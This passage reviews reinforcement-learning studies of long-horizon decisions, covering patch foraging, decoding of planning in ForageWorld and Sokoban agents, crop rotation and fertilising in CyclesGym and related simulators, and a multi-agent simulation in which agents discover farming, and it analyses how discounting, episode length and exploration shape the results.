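A predator can also show restraint without foresight if eating lowers its reward. In the simulations of *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), predators inherit the weights of their rewards, and the weight for eating can evolve to be negative. The study suggests that this may help predators with large mouths hunt sustainably.

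### When to leave a patch

A forager that can move elsewhere has to decide how far to deplete one patch of food before travelling to the next. Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) studied this decision in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*. Their agents moved around a simulated 32-metre square with two patches, in episodes of 3,600 steps. Each step inside a patch gave a reward about 1% smaller than the last, so the reward halved every 69 steps. Travelling between patches gave no reward. As soon as an agent entered one patch, the other refilled.

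A forager that does not discount future rewards should leave a patch when the reward per step there falls to the average for the whole environment, including travel. If it stayed longer, it would earn less per step than it gets on average by moving on. Eric Charnov published this result, the marginal value theorem, in 1976.

Discounting changes the answer because the journey comes first and the fresh patch later. Let V be the discounted return from the moment of arrival at a full patch, and let the journey take τ steps. Leaving now is worth γ^τV. Staying for one more step earns a reward r but delays everything else by a step, so it is worth r + γ·γ^τV. The two are equal when

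r = (1 − γ)γ^τV.

The agent should stay while r is larger than the right-hand side and leave once r is smaller. As γ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches the average reward per step, which gives the marginal value theorem.

V depends on how long the agent stays in later patches. Wispinski and colleagues found the optimal stay by simulation. At each level of depletion, they compared leaving at once with staying for one more step. Both options were followed by 5,000 steps of alternating between a fixed stay and a fixed journey. For each fixed stay, they found the step at which the two options had the same discounted return. The fixed stay is optimal when it ends at that same step, so that the agent spends as long in the current patch as in each later one.

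For these patches and a journey of 50 steps, the formula gives a best stay of 86 steps without discounting, 88 at γ = 0.999, 109 at 0.99 and 181 at 0.97. As in the fishery, moderate discounting reduces the average reward only slightly. Staying 109 steps instead of 86 lowers it by less than 2%, while staying 181 steps lowers it by about 15%.

Wispinski and colleagues trained twelve agents, three at each of four discount factors, using an algorithm with no explicit model of the environment. On average, the agents left a patch after 122 steps and travelled for 58, and they stayed longer when the patches were further apart. They stayed 15.8 steps longer than the marginal value theorem prescribes, but only 0.9 steps longer than the discounted optimum, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Agents with a higher discount factor also came closer to the undiscounted optimum. Most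 of the apparent error was therefore a correct response to the discounted objective.

Although the average was 0.9 steps, the agents stayed too long when the patches were 6 or 8 metres apart and left too early at 12 metres. The calculation also used each agent's own average travel time, so slow or roundabout routes did not count as mistakes.

Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, with two patches only 3 to 9 steps apart. DreamerV2, an algorithm that learns to predict its environment and practises on the predictions, stayed about as long as the marginal value theorem prescribes. PPO stayed much longer, and its stays were longest where the best stay was shortest. Discounting could not explain this error, because with such short journeys even γ = 0.99 lengthens the best stay by at most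 about three steps.

Fonseca and colleagues credit DreamerV2's success to its ability to anticipate. However, they did not tune any of the algorithms, and they trained them for 1.5 million steps, while Wispinski and colleagues trained their agents for 120 million. The difference between DreamerV2 and PPO suggests that a predictive model speeds up learning in this task, but it doesn't show that PPO would still overstay after longer training or with better settings.

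Neither experiment required the agent to let a patch recover. *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (Kilpatrick and El Hady, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which patches refill gradually between visits. In this model, the policy with the highest reward settles into a regular circuit of the rich patches. How fast patches refill determines whether the forager learns about the whole environment or keeps returning to a few good patches.

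### Reading future positions from a network

Patches also refill slowly in ForageWorld, which Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. The agent lives on a 96-by-96 grid but sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It must find cows to eat, drink from lakes, sleep and avoid predators. Its reward at each step depends on how many of its four reserves (health, food, water and energy) are above half. After each death, the agent starts again in a new landscape.

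Episodes could last up to 100,000 steps, but most ended earlier when the agent died. Trained agents ate about once every 95 steps, so at γ = 0.99 the next meal was typically near the end of the 100-step effective horizon. The agents learned with PPO at λ = 0.8, so actions received direct credit for rewards only about five steps ahead, and learning from later rewards depended on the value estimate.

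In each new landscape, the agents first explored in widening loops and later went directly to food patches they had already found. They had a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries information from one step to the next, but no built-in map or predictive model. Agents without this recurrent memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues tested whether they could predict where the agent would go from the network's activity. At every step, they recorded the agent's position and the activity of the network's 512 units. They then fitted a weighted sum of the 512 values to predict the agent's position, relative to its starting point, a fixed number of steps later, using separate weights for each delay. They fitted the weights on the first three quarters of each episode and tested the predictions on the last quarter. For comparison, they used the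 average distance the agent travels in the same time.

The predictions beat this baseline up to 50 to 100 steps ahead, and the same method recovered past positions over a similar range. In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) say that the agents planned visits up to hundreds of steps ahead, but the decoding supports only the shorter range.

Even within that range, an agent's future position can be predictable without a plan. If an agent always walks towards the nearest known food, its position and surroundings may be enough to predict where it will be in 50 steps. The baseline does not rule this out, because it uses only the distance agents usually cover. The 2026 article acknowledges that planning can hardly be distinguished from following a simple heuristic by behaviour alone.

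The training also encouraged the network to store positions. Besides maximising reward, the network had to output the agent's current position relative to the start, and an extra training signal corrected this output with the true coordinates. Without this signal, the decoding fell to chance, and the agents did worse in large landscapes. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), who present a simpler foraging environment in *Forager*, point out that the signal gives the agent privileged information. They add that the ForageWorld agents needed many parallel copies of the environment. Training used 1,024 copies and took 3 billion steps.

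Stronger evidence of planning would come from changing the network activity that seems to encode a plan and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report no such intervention, but Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) carried one out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. They first showed that the network's activity predicted future moves and pushes much better than the visible board did. The predictions also improved when the agent had extra time to compute before its first move, as expected if it were working out a plan.

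Bush and colleagues then altered the activity to make the agent take a longer route than it would normally choose. This worked in 90% to 99% of levels for the agent's own path and in 56% to 81% for the path of a box, depending on the network layer. Random changes of similar size worked in at most about a third of levels. This is good evidence that the agent used the encoded plans, although Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan this way.

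Information that a decoder can read may still have little influence on what the agent does. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studied another Sokoban network and tried to change the agent's next action. This succeeded 53% of the time when the study changed the parts of the network it had identified as encoding the agent's movement, but only 21% of the time when it changed activity along the directions that a decoder used to read that movement.

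The ForageWorld decoding is also limited as evidence about strategies that depend on regrowth, because it predicts where the agent will be but not how much food the agent expects to find there. The agents' choices give little sign that they were waiting for patches to refill. Across 7,978 decisions about which patch to revisit, they preferred patches where they had seen more cows and patches they had visited more recently. Other things being equal, an agent that timed its visits to regrowth would favour patches it had left alone for longer.

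## Fertiliser and crop rotation: training on one year or on many

On a farm, the renewable stock can be the nitrogen in the soil. Maize takes up a lot of it, soybeans can get theirs from the air, and what one crop leaves behind feeds the next. In *Learning Long-Term Crop Management Strategies with CyclesGym*, Turchetta, Corinzia and colleagues (2022) trained agents to fertilise and rotate crops in a simulation that carries soil conditions over from year to year. They also trained policies on one-year episodes and ran them for two and five years, which directly tests how well short episodes prepare an agent for longer ones.

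### Fertilising week by week

CyclesGym lets a learning algorithm control Cycles, a crop model that simulates plant growth and the flow of water, carbon and nitrogen through the soil day by day. The crop takes up some of the fertiliser, and some washes out or escapes as gas. The rest stays in the soil, where decaying plants also release nitrogen. Earlier environments of this kind simulated only one year, so the condition of the soil at the end of the year had no effect on the agent's later rewards.

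In the fertiliser task, the agent grows maize every year on a field in Rock Springs, Pennsylvania. Each week it applies one of 11 amounts of nitrogen, from 0 to 150 kg per hectare. The reward is the value of the harvest minus the cost of the nitrogen. The agent observes the weather, the crop, the nitrogen in the soil and the date. In episodes longer than a year, it also observes how many years are left.

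Turchetta and colleagues used PPO with the default settings of the Stable-Baselines3 library (γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95). They trained policies on episodes of one, two or five years. Every training run covered 3,000 simulated years, so all the policies had the same total experience. The table shows the average yearly profit in thousands of dollars per hectare.

| Policy | Run for 1 year | Run for 2 years | Run for 5 years |
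|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on episodes of the same length | 2.05 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Trained on one-year episodes | 2.05 | 1.93 | 1.74 |
| Learned calendar, same length | 2.04 | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| Schedule supplied with Cycles | 1.87 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Schedule based on Pennsylvania advice | 1.86 | 1.65 | 1.57 |
| No fertiliser | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The learned calendar comes from PPO agents that observed only the date, the years left and the nitrogen applied so far. The two schedules apply fixed amounts in the same weeks every year.

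Over five years, the policies trained on single years earned 14% less than those trained on five-year episodes. They also earned less than the learned calendar, which could not observe the soil. In this task, training on later years helped more than observing the field. The one-year policies still earned more than both fixed schedules. However, Turchetta and colleagues note that expert advice also considers environmental rules, which the reward ignores.

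The profits of the one-year policies also varied more over five years than over one. The standard error of their average profit was about 10 dollars per hectare over one year and 60 over five. With 20 training runs, that implies a typical spread between policies of about 45 dollars per hectare over one year and 270 over five. Policies that did equally well in training probably left the field in quite different states, because the one-year reward didn't depend on the field's final state.

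### Why the later years were less profitable

The averages can be split into years by assuming that the first year of a longer run earns as much as a one-year run. On that assumption, the one-year policies earned about 1.81 in the second year and 1.61 a year in the last three. Profit under the schedule supplied with Cycles fell from 1.87 in the first year to about 1.45 in the second and stayed near 1.5 after that. Without fertiliser, profit fell from 0.74 to about 0.2, then averaged 0.3.

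The drop under a fixed schedule suggests that the starting soil contains a reserve of nitrogen, which benefits the first harvest most. In one-year training, every reset restores this reserve at no cost. The best policy for a single year should use it up and buy less fertiliser, because nitrogen left in the ground after harvest adds nothing to the reward. If this explanation is right, the fault lies in the objective, which gives no reward for maintaining the soil.

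Another possible cause is that the one-year policies were never trained on a field that had already grown maize under their management. From the second year on, their soil observations may have fallen outside the range they were trained on, and a neural network can respond badly to such inputs even if the soil still holds plenty of nitrogen.

Both explanations are inferences. Turchetta and colleagues measured the fall in profit, but they did not report how much nitrogen the one-year policies applied in later years or how much was left in the soil. Starting one-year episodes on fields that have already carried several crops could separate the two causes. The policies would then be trained on depleted soil but still not rewarded for avoiding further depletion, so any remaining loss over five years would point to the one-year objective.

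The high profits of the policies trained on five-year episodes do not prove that they conserved nitrogen either. Many of the learned policies applied substantially more nitrogen than the fixed schedules did, often in small weekly amounts. They may have bought enough each year to replace what the crop took out, which would pay off at the next harvest and require no planning beyond it.

### A true end or an interruption

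A training program can treat the last step of an episode in two ways, and Pardo and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the task. If the task really does end there, no rewards follow, and the value estimate V should learn from the last reward r alone. If the time limit is only a convenience for training, the algorithm should treat it as an interruption and learn from

r + γV(s′),

where s′ is the situation at the moment of the reset. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, the documentation of a widely used interface for training environments, calls the first case termination and the second truncation. Before version 0.26, the interface used a single signal for both, which made them easy to confuse.

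As in the fishery, an agent facing a true end can time its last moves only if it knows how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can jump once for a reward of 1 but then loses 1 at every later step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, but an agent that doesn't know how much time is left can do no better than never jumping.

Another of their examples shows what goes wrong when the two cases are mixed up. An agent on a small grid can reach a goal worth 20 or one worth 50, each move subtracts 1 from its reward, and the episode stops after three steps. An agent that gets the remaining time as an input walks to the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays put. If training treats the limit as an interruption, the agent learns to head for the goal worth 50, however far away it is. The usual setup at the time treated the limit as a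 true end but did not give the agent the remaining time. It produced an agent that always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time, which is wrong under either objective.

A high γ makes this confusion worse. When Pardo and colleagues trained PPO on standard simulated robots without the remaining time as an input, it often became unstable at γ = 1, because situations that looked the same were followed by very different total rewards. Strategies that span many seasons need a γ close to 1, so they are especially prone to this problem.

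Pardo and colleagues' results with a simulated one-legged hopping robot show how much it can matter how training handles the time limit. Trained on 300-step episodes with the remaining time as an input, the robot learned to dive forwards just before the limit to gain distance, though it would have fallen if the simulation had continued. The fishing agent similarly takes the whole stock in the last year. When the researchers treated the limit as an interruption, a robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements from this treatment, particularly for simulated robots that often reach the time limit.

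So training on short episodes does not have to produce a short-sighted policy, but the hopping robot's task was easier in this respect than farming. Hopping repeats many times within 200 steps, so the situation at the time limit resembles earlier ones from which the robot carried on. In one-year episodes, the agent never farms the same soil for a following year, so the algorithm would add γV(s′) for a depleted field without any experience of what such a field earns. Pardo and colleagues note that the method needs reliable predictions and recommend varied starting situations when episodes are short. For CyclesGym, this again means starting some episodes on used soil.

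The multi-year fertiliser agents observed the date and the number of years left, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for tasks with a true end. The training software may still have treated that end as an interruption. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Changelog* (2022), PPO has treated time limits this way since version 1.4.0, but only when the environment uses a component called TimeLimit. Turchetta and colleagues used version 1.5.0, so the treatment depends on how CyclesGym signalled the end of an episode.

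### The same γ with weekly and yearly steps

Turchetta and colleagues kept γ = 0.99 for a second task, in which the agent chooses a crop once a year. Because each step is a year instead of a week, the agent discounts future rewards much less over the same period.

| At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 | Weekly steps | Yearly steps |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 1.9 years | 100 years |
| Weight of a reward 1 year away | 0.59 | 0.99 |
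| Weight of a reward 5 years away | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Reach of direct credit, 1/(1−γλ) | 17 weeks | 17 years |

Suppose that a soil treatment costs 2 at the start of an episode and raises profit by 1 in every later year, and that the discount factor γ is 0.99 per step. In a five-year episode with weekly steps, the four returns have a discounted value of only 1.28, so the best policy is to skip the treatment, even though it would return twice its cost without discounting. In an 18-year episode with yearly steps, the 17 returns have a discounted value of 15.5, and the treatment is clearly worthwhile. The weekly agent would need a γ of about 0.9998 to have an effective horizon of 100 years.

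When steps are short, discounting affects decisions even within a season. The agent pays for nitrogen immediately, but maize harvested 20 weeks later counts for only 82% of its value. Training therefore slightly undervalues early applications, although the profits in the table above are not discounted.

The default λ also suits the two tasks differently. With weekly steps, an action in midsummer gets direct credit for that year's harvest but very little for anything in the next year. A reward 52 weeks later has a direct weight of 0.04, compared with 0.59 in the objective, so the value estimate has to supply nearly all the credit for nitrogen saved for next year. With yearly steps, direct credit covers most of an 18-year episode.

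### Choosing the year's crop

In the crop-choice task, the agent decides each spring whether to plant maize or soybeans and in which week, from early April to mid-June. It can't fertilise. Episodes last about 18 years, and each training run covered 170,000 simulated years. One group of agents observed 11 measures of soil nitrogen, while another observed only which crops they had planted in earlier years.

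Both groups learned to plant soybeans in most years and maize occasionally. The table compares them with the two best fixed sequences, again in thousands of dollars per hectare per year. The agents' figures are averages over five training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

| Site and years | Soybeans every year | Two years of soybeans, one of maize | Agents observing soil nitrogen | Agents observing crop history |
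|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training site and years | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.35 (1.35–1.36) | 1.36 (1.36–1.36) |
| Same site, later years | 1.26 | 1.27 | 1.29 (1.24–1.32) | 1.31 (1.30–1.32) |
| New site | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.18 (1.04–1.22) | 1.24 (1.21–1.25) |
| New site, 1980–2015 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.13 (0.74–1.25) | 1.12 (1.03–1.20) |

In training, the agents that observed the soil earned about 4% more than the best fixed sequence. Some of this gain may come from earlier planting rather than rotation. The fixed sequences use a recommended planting date, while the agents usually planted soybeans around the start of April, which gave the crop longer to grow. On a real farm, planting so early risks frost damage, and Turchetta and colleagues suspect that the simulator makes the crop too tolerant of cold.

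It is also unclear how much foresight the rotation requires. Soybeans are partly an investment, but they also bring in money in the year they are planted. Without fertiliser, a second maize crop in a row yields poorly, so even an agent with γ = 0 might switch to soybeans after a year of maize because they would earn more that year. Planting soybeans in a year when maize would have earned more would be evidence of foresight. Turchetta and colleagues did not train a short-sighted agent for comparison.

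Planning ahead brings little reward at the training site, where two years of soybeans followed by one of maize earned slightly less than soybeans every year. At the new site, the same rotation earned 6% more than soybeans alone. The agents that observed the soil had never trained at the new site, and on average they earned less there than the rotation did.

On the longest test, neither group matched the fixed rotation on average, and the worst run earned only 0.74. The test changes both the site and the number of years, so the length may not be the only cause. The results were worse still in a version of the task with optional winter cover crops. On the longest test, the agents averaged 1.09 when they observed the soil and 1.01 when they observed crop history, compared with 1.24 for the best fixed sequences.

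Crop history was at least as useful as the soil measurements in every test except the longest, where the two were about equal. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that the soil measurements leave out important facts, such as how much soybean residue is on the field or among the roots, where it can release nitrogen later. The crop history contains this information indirectly. It also lets the agent estimate how much nitrogen is in the soil, because every episode starts with the same soil and the crops are the main cause of later changes.

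There may be another reason, which Turchetta and colleagues did not test. A record of past crops also shows how many years have passed. In episodes of fixed length, an agent could use this to work out when the end is near, then plant maize to use up the nitrogen before the reset. The agents that observed only the soil did not have this count of years. On the longest test, though, the record grew longer than any the agents had trained on, which may help explain why its advantage disappeared.

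### Orchards and a 19-year rotation

Fruit trees carry over more from year to year than annual crops, which leave only the soil changed for the next season. *WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) adapts another crop model, WOFOST, to pear and jujube trees. In this version, roots and stems survive the winter, leaves and fruit regrow each season, and growth slows as the tree ages.

Solow and colleagues trained three common algorithms, PPO, DQN and SAC, to fertilise and irrigate jujube trees over three seasons. None of them matched a simple schedule that alternated nitrogen and water. In a single simulated season of wheat, the same algorithms clearly outperformed such a schedule. The two tests differed in crop as well as number of seasons, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of a longer task.

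Discounting alone hardly explains the result for jujube. The agents acted every two weeks, so three years take about 78 steps, and at γ = 0.99 a reward at the end would still have almost half its weight. The agents could also have chosen the same amounts of nitrogen and water as the schedule. Exploration or credit assignment therefore seems the more likely difficulty, although Solow and colleagues did not test them separately.

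Computing time is also a problem, because a three-year jujube simulation takes about two seconds and running a million of them one after another would take 23 days. WOFOSTGym doesn't support crop rotation.

Designers can avoid the long wait by rewarding rotation directly. Wang and Knowling, in *More Profits in Good Years, Less Risk in Bad*, trained PPO to choose between canola, lentils and wheat each year on a farm in South Australia. Their reward combines profit with a small penalty for repeating a crop too often and a small bonus for growing different crops within three years. An agent can learn to rotate from the penalty and bonus without connecting this year's crop to later yields. The approach makes sense if the designer knows what rotation is worth, but it gives little evidence of whether an agent would discover rotation for itself.

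Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgriManager*, also used the Cycles model, with a 19-year rotation of maize and soybeans. The reward was gross revenue, and crop prices in the tests differed from those in training. Gui and colleagues scaled the results so that a scripted maize–soybean rotation scores 1 and a policy that picks option zero (maize in the earliest planting week) every year scores 0.

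PPO scored 0.99 on average and did worst when maize prices were high, with 0.91. It used γ = 1 and λ = 0.99, so both the objective and direct credit covered all 19 years, but it still only matched the script. However, it was handicapped by making only one pass over each batch of experience, while the default in Stable-Baselines3 is ten.

A small language model, Qwen3-4B, scored 1.07 after reinforcement learning with the same number of simulated episodes. The training algorithm, GRPO, compared four attempts at each 19-year scenario and reinforced the choices made in those with higher totals. GRPO needs no value estimate, so training did not depend on passing the benefit of a soybean crop back through such an estimate one year at a time.

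The language model also started with knowledge that PPO lacked. Its instructions included the fact that soybeans fix nitrogen and can help the cereals that follow, along with advice to consider future years and not simply plant the crop with the highest price. The model therefore did not have to discover the idea of rotation through exploration. It still needed training to apply the advice, since the untrained model scored only 0.54 with the same information, and 0.16 when asked to reason before answering.

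## A simulated society that discovers farming

The agents in this simulated society are rewarded only for eating, and they have to find out for themselves that weeding, sowing and watering lead to more food later. Hamon (2025) describes the first version in *Vers des dynamiques ouvertes en vie artificielle et intelligence artificielle*, as a joint project with Martí Sánchez-Fibla and Ricard Solé, supervised by Clément Moulin-Frier. In 2026 the four researchers presented a fuller set of experiments, with larger populations and a changing food supply.

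A seasonal cycle lasts 40 steps, 20 of summer and 20 of winter. An episode lasts 1,024 steps, which is 25 cycles and another summer. The group's description also gives 40 cycles per episode, but 40 is the number of steps in a cycle. Training runs for a million episodes, or about a billion steps.

### A crop, a weed and a wild food

The world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells with a 5 by 5 pool of water in the middle. Three kinds of plant grow there. The crop is edible and spreads by seed. The weed also spreads by seed, but it gives no reward and competes with the crop for space. The wild food is edible, appears at random during the summer and needs no care.

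At the start of each summer, the simulation draws for every cell whether a crop plant, a weed or nothing sprouts. The crop's score in this draw is

αs/(1 + βw),

where s and w are the numbers of crop and weed seeds in the cell, α is the crop's germination rate and β measures how strongly weed seeds hold it back. If β is 0.5, for example, four weed seeds divide the crop's score by three, and getting rid of two of them raises the score by half. The weed has a similar score and a slight advantage, so without any agents the crop almost disappears in the course of an episode.

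During the last ten steps of summer, crop plants and weeds scatter seeds over their own cell and the eight around it. When winter begins, all the plants die and only the seeds remain. Agents can't store food, so they earn nothing until the next summer.

Wild food is worth 1. The crop becomes more valuable as it ripens. A ripe crop plant is worth 0.5 if its cell has been dry all season, and each step the cell was wet adds another 0.5. An untended crop plant is therefore worth less than wild food, but a well-watered one is worth much more. An agent receives the same small penalty for each harvest and each weed it pulls up.

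The main experiments have four agents in this world. They can move, harvest, and pick up or put down water and seeds. In the thesis version, they can also shield the crop plants around them for one step, so that no agent can harvest those plants. Agents can move and harvest in the same step. Hamon chose this because slower weeding would have required longer seasons, which would have made credit assignment harder.

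Each agent observes the 11 by 11 cells around it, what it is carrying and the time of the season. It doesn't observe how many cycles have passed, so it can't know to skip weeding in the last summer, when no later harvest would benefit. Its policy is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and takes in the last 128 steps, a little over three cycles. The agents train separately with PPO, each on its own experience, using Hamon's open-source program *transformerXL_PPO_JAX*.

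### One cycle of farm work

Trained farmers remove weeds mainly in summer and spread seeds and water mainly in winter, while untrained agents behave the same way in both seasons.

If the agent pulls up a weed before the last ten steps of summer, the weed scatters no seeds and the next crop has less competition. Weeding doesn't help the current summer's crop, because seeds sprout only once per cycle, so the first extra harvest comes 31 to 59 steps later. In the meantime, the agent has taken the harvest penalty and lost time it could have spent eating.

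The agent gives up much less by sowing in winter, because there is nothing to eat then. It loses only a few steps and takes a small penalty for putting things down. The seed can sprout at the start of the next summer, in which case the harvest follows at most 39 steps after sowing. By the loss rates in Hamon's thesis, a seed that fails to sprout has about an 80% chance of lasting another cycle.

Water spread in winter also starts to help the next summer, by making the crop more valuable. In the 2026 version, it also roughly doubles a crop plant's chances of scattering seeds. In the thesis version, water on a cell has a 0.5% chance of evaporating at each step, so it lasts 200 steps, or five cycles, on average and can benefit later crops too.

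A crop plant that an agent eats before the last ten steps of summer leaves no seeds. If the agent waits until the end of summer, it gets a ripe plant as well as the seeds, and it loses nothing by eating the plant then, because winter would kill the plant anyway. But an agent can harvest only one cell per step, so it can't leave a whole field until the last moment, and a neighbour may eat the plants first.

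All this work therefore begins to produce a benefit within a cycle and a half. The benefit can grow afterwards, because each additional crop plant scatters its own seeds.

### Where farming appeared

Hamon trained groups of four agents at four discount factors (0.85, 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999) and four growth rates of wild food. The growth rate, which is the chance that wild food appears on a cell, varied 32-fold, from 0.0014 to 0.0448. The results are averages over three training runs for each of the 16 combinations.

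With a low γ or plenty of wild food, the agents remained foragers. They roamed widely, ate wild food and did little to help the crop. With scarce wild food and γ = 0.999, they farmed. They watered, sowed and weeded far more, moved less, ate fewer wild plants and earned a much higher total reward. The transition between the two outcomes was narrow. Each combination had three runs, so an average in the transition could mean that all the groups farmed a little or that one group farmed a lot.

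The farmers usually worked a field next to the pool, where water was close and no weeds could invade from the pool's side. During training, the average number of weeds next to a crop plant fell as the agents cleared the ground around it. Within an episode, trained agents greatly increased the amount of crop from one cycle to the next, while untrained agents hardly changed it.

In one run that Hamon followed closely, with γ = 0.999 and a wild food growth rate of 0.0112, the agents switched to farming gradually. They began to put down water early in training, and the amount of crop then rose steadily while foraging and movement declined. The agents crowded together and shielded the crop more often for a while, then did less of both.

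One group also divided the work. One agent did all the watering, and another did most of the sowing and shielding but less weeding than the rest. But in most groups that farmed, every agent did nearly every job. In groups of four, Hamon found no agent that lived off the field without contributing.

### What the discount factor changes

The table gives two thresholds for each γ in the sweep. The first, 1/γ⁴⁰, is the growth per cycle at which a stand of crop plants offsets the discount. The second applies to a group that earns nothing for five cycles while it builds up its fields. It is the multiple of foragers' income that the group must earn for the rest of the episode to do better than they do over the whole episode.

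| γ | Effective horizon | Growth needed per cycle | Income needed after five lean cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 7 steps | 666-fold | over 100 trillion times |
| 0.99 | 2½ cycles | 1.49-fold | 7.5 times |
| 0.995 | 5 cycles | 1.22-fold | 2.8 times |
| 0.999 | 25 cycles | 1.04-fold | 1.4 times |

A discount factor of γ = 0.85 is enough to explain why nobody farmed, because even a harvest 20 steps away keeps just 4% of its value.

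The failure at γ = 0.99 is harder to explain. By the group's formula, water spread in winter can add several points to the value of one crop plant the next summer, and at least two-thirds of that gain remains after discounting. Four agents eat from the same field, so the one that brought the water may get only a quarter of the benefit, but even that could make up for a few steps in a season without food. An agent with perfect knowledge would probably do at least some farming.

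Hamon writes that agriculture emerges fully only at a very high γ, so weaker forms may emerge at lower values. A small watered patch may be worthwhile at 0.99, while clearing a large field may need 0.999. Nobody has calculated the best policy for this world, so we don't know how much farming is optimal under each objective.

The sweep also cannot separate the objective from the learning algorithm, because γ affects both. A higher γ usually makes value estimates harder to learn, so the change in objective probably contributed to the success at 0.999. But a higher γ also gives next summer's gain more weight in the decision to sow, and PPO can more easily distinguish a larger gain from the noise of weather, weeds and other agents. The same small patch could be worth sowing at both values of γ, yet PPO might learn to sow it only at the higher one.

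### Repayment in the next season that compounds

The agents may need to look much less than 25 cycles ahead, even though the episode and the effective horizon are both that long. Farming here brings a small reward the next summer and more in each summer after that.

Suppose an investment of 3 yields 1 in the next cycle, and the gain grows by 30% per cycle for ten cycles as the additional plants drop more seeds. The total gain is 42.6. A second investment of 3 yields the same total, but all of it in the tenth cycle. The table gives the discounted value of each investment, with the payback time in brackets.

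| γ | Gain that compounds from the next cycle | Single gain after ten cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.9 (7 cycles) | 0.8 (never) |
| 0.995 | 11.0 (4 cycles) | 5.7 (10 cycles) |
| 0.999 | 31.8 (3 cycles) | 28.6 (10 cycles) |

At γ = 0.999, both investments are worth about ten times what the agent gives up to make them, but the compounding one is much easier to learn. It produces an extra harvest within about 40 steps. From that harvest, the agent can learn to value a field with more crop, then a field with more seeds, and so on, with some real reward at every stage. The late investment gives no reward for 400 steps, and until the agent has received that reward at least once, it can't distinguish the investment from wasted effort.

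Farming in this simulation resembles a compounding investment, because it gives an early reward that later grows. Its discovery is better evidence that the agents can find sequences of actions with this kind of reward than that they would plant trees that bear no fruit for ten cycles, for which it is only weak evidence. The growth is also limited, because the grid has only 900 cells and a field can't expand once it fills the available space.

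The same difference affects how much episode length matters. In the example at γ = 0.999, the compounding investment breaks even within three cycles, while the late investment needs at least ten. Even a five-cycle episode would therefore be long enough for the compounding investment to produce a net gain.

### Why plenty of wild food prevents farming

With γ = 0.999, the agents still failed to farm when wild food was abundant. This is unlikely to be the fault of the objective. Hamon points out that the growth of wild food does not change how much the crop can yield, and that farmers earned much more than foragers even in comparison with the richest worlds. (In the 2026 version, wild food can take over a cell with a crop plant on it, so the two are not completely independent, but a farmer can at least eat the intruder.)

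These totals are undiscounted, and farmers earn more of their income late in the episode than foragers do, but discounting at γ = 0.999 makes only a modest difference. A group that earned nothing for five cycles and then 1.4 times as much as foragers would still have a higher discounted total.

A second experiment also suggests that exploration matters. PPO can include an exploration bonus, which favours policies that spread their choices over many actions. Hamon varied the weight of this bonus from 0.018 to 0.060, with γ fixed at 0.999 and the same four growth rates of wild food. Farming appeared when the bonus was large and wild food scarce, and foraging prevailed when the bonus was small and wild food plentiful. The bonus doesn't change how much food a field yields, so it must affect the outcome mainly through learning.

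Hamon describes foraging as a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would be better. The rewards suggest this could happen because the separate parts of farming don't help an agent until it combines them. A forager in a rich world walks from one wild plant to the next. If it waters a crop plant, it will probably be somewhere else when the plant ripens. If it eats a dry crop plant, it gets half the reward it would get from wild food.

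In a poor world, an agent has less to lose by staying near a patch of crop, which it can then improve in small steps. The crop is already growing when the episode starts, and a single bucket of water makes it more valuable. The agent may learn to water plants it already eats, then to weed around them, and then to sow more. The early rise in watering fits this account. The Deep Sea test does not allow this gradual learning, because its only reward comes after a complete sequence of correct moves.

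The group compares the result with archaeological evidence that domestication rarely began where food was plentiful. The simulation supports one possible explanation, that people with enough wild food never came across a better alternative. It can't rule out others, such as that people knew about cultivation but didn't think it was worth the work.

### Farming that persists when wild food returns

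In a further experiment, the group gradually varied the growth of wild food during training, so that the food went from abundant to scarce and back. The agents began as foragers and switched to farming during the shortage. When wild food became abundant again, they kept farming.

At the same growth rate and the same γ, the agents thus foraged early in training and farmed late in training. With only one agent, at most one of these policies could have been much better than the other, and the difference in behavior would have to come from what the agent had learned before. With four agents, both policies could be stable, because an agent that farms among three foragers may lose most of its crop to them, whereas an agent that farms among farmers shares in what they grow.

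The agents keep farming after the shortage because they learned during it how to turn a new grid into a field. Each episode starts with freshly scattered seeds and randomly placed agents, so only the agents' trained networks carry over, not the fields they built. This fits the view that agents in rich worlds fail to farm because they don't discover how.

The group also wrote a simpler mathematical model to explain why farming persists. It follows the share A of the population that farms, which changes according to

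dA/dt = A(1 − A)(π_A − π_F),

where π_A and π_F are the current payoffs of farming and foraging. Farming spreads whenever it pays more at that moment. Another equation describes the share of land under wild food, P₃:

dP₃/dt = μ(1 − P₃) − κH(A)P₃.

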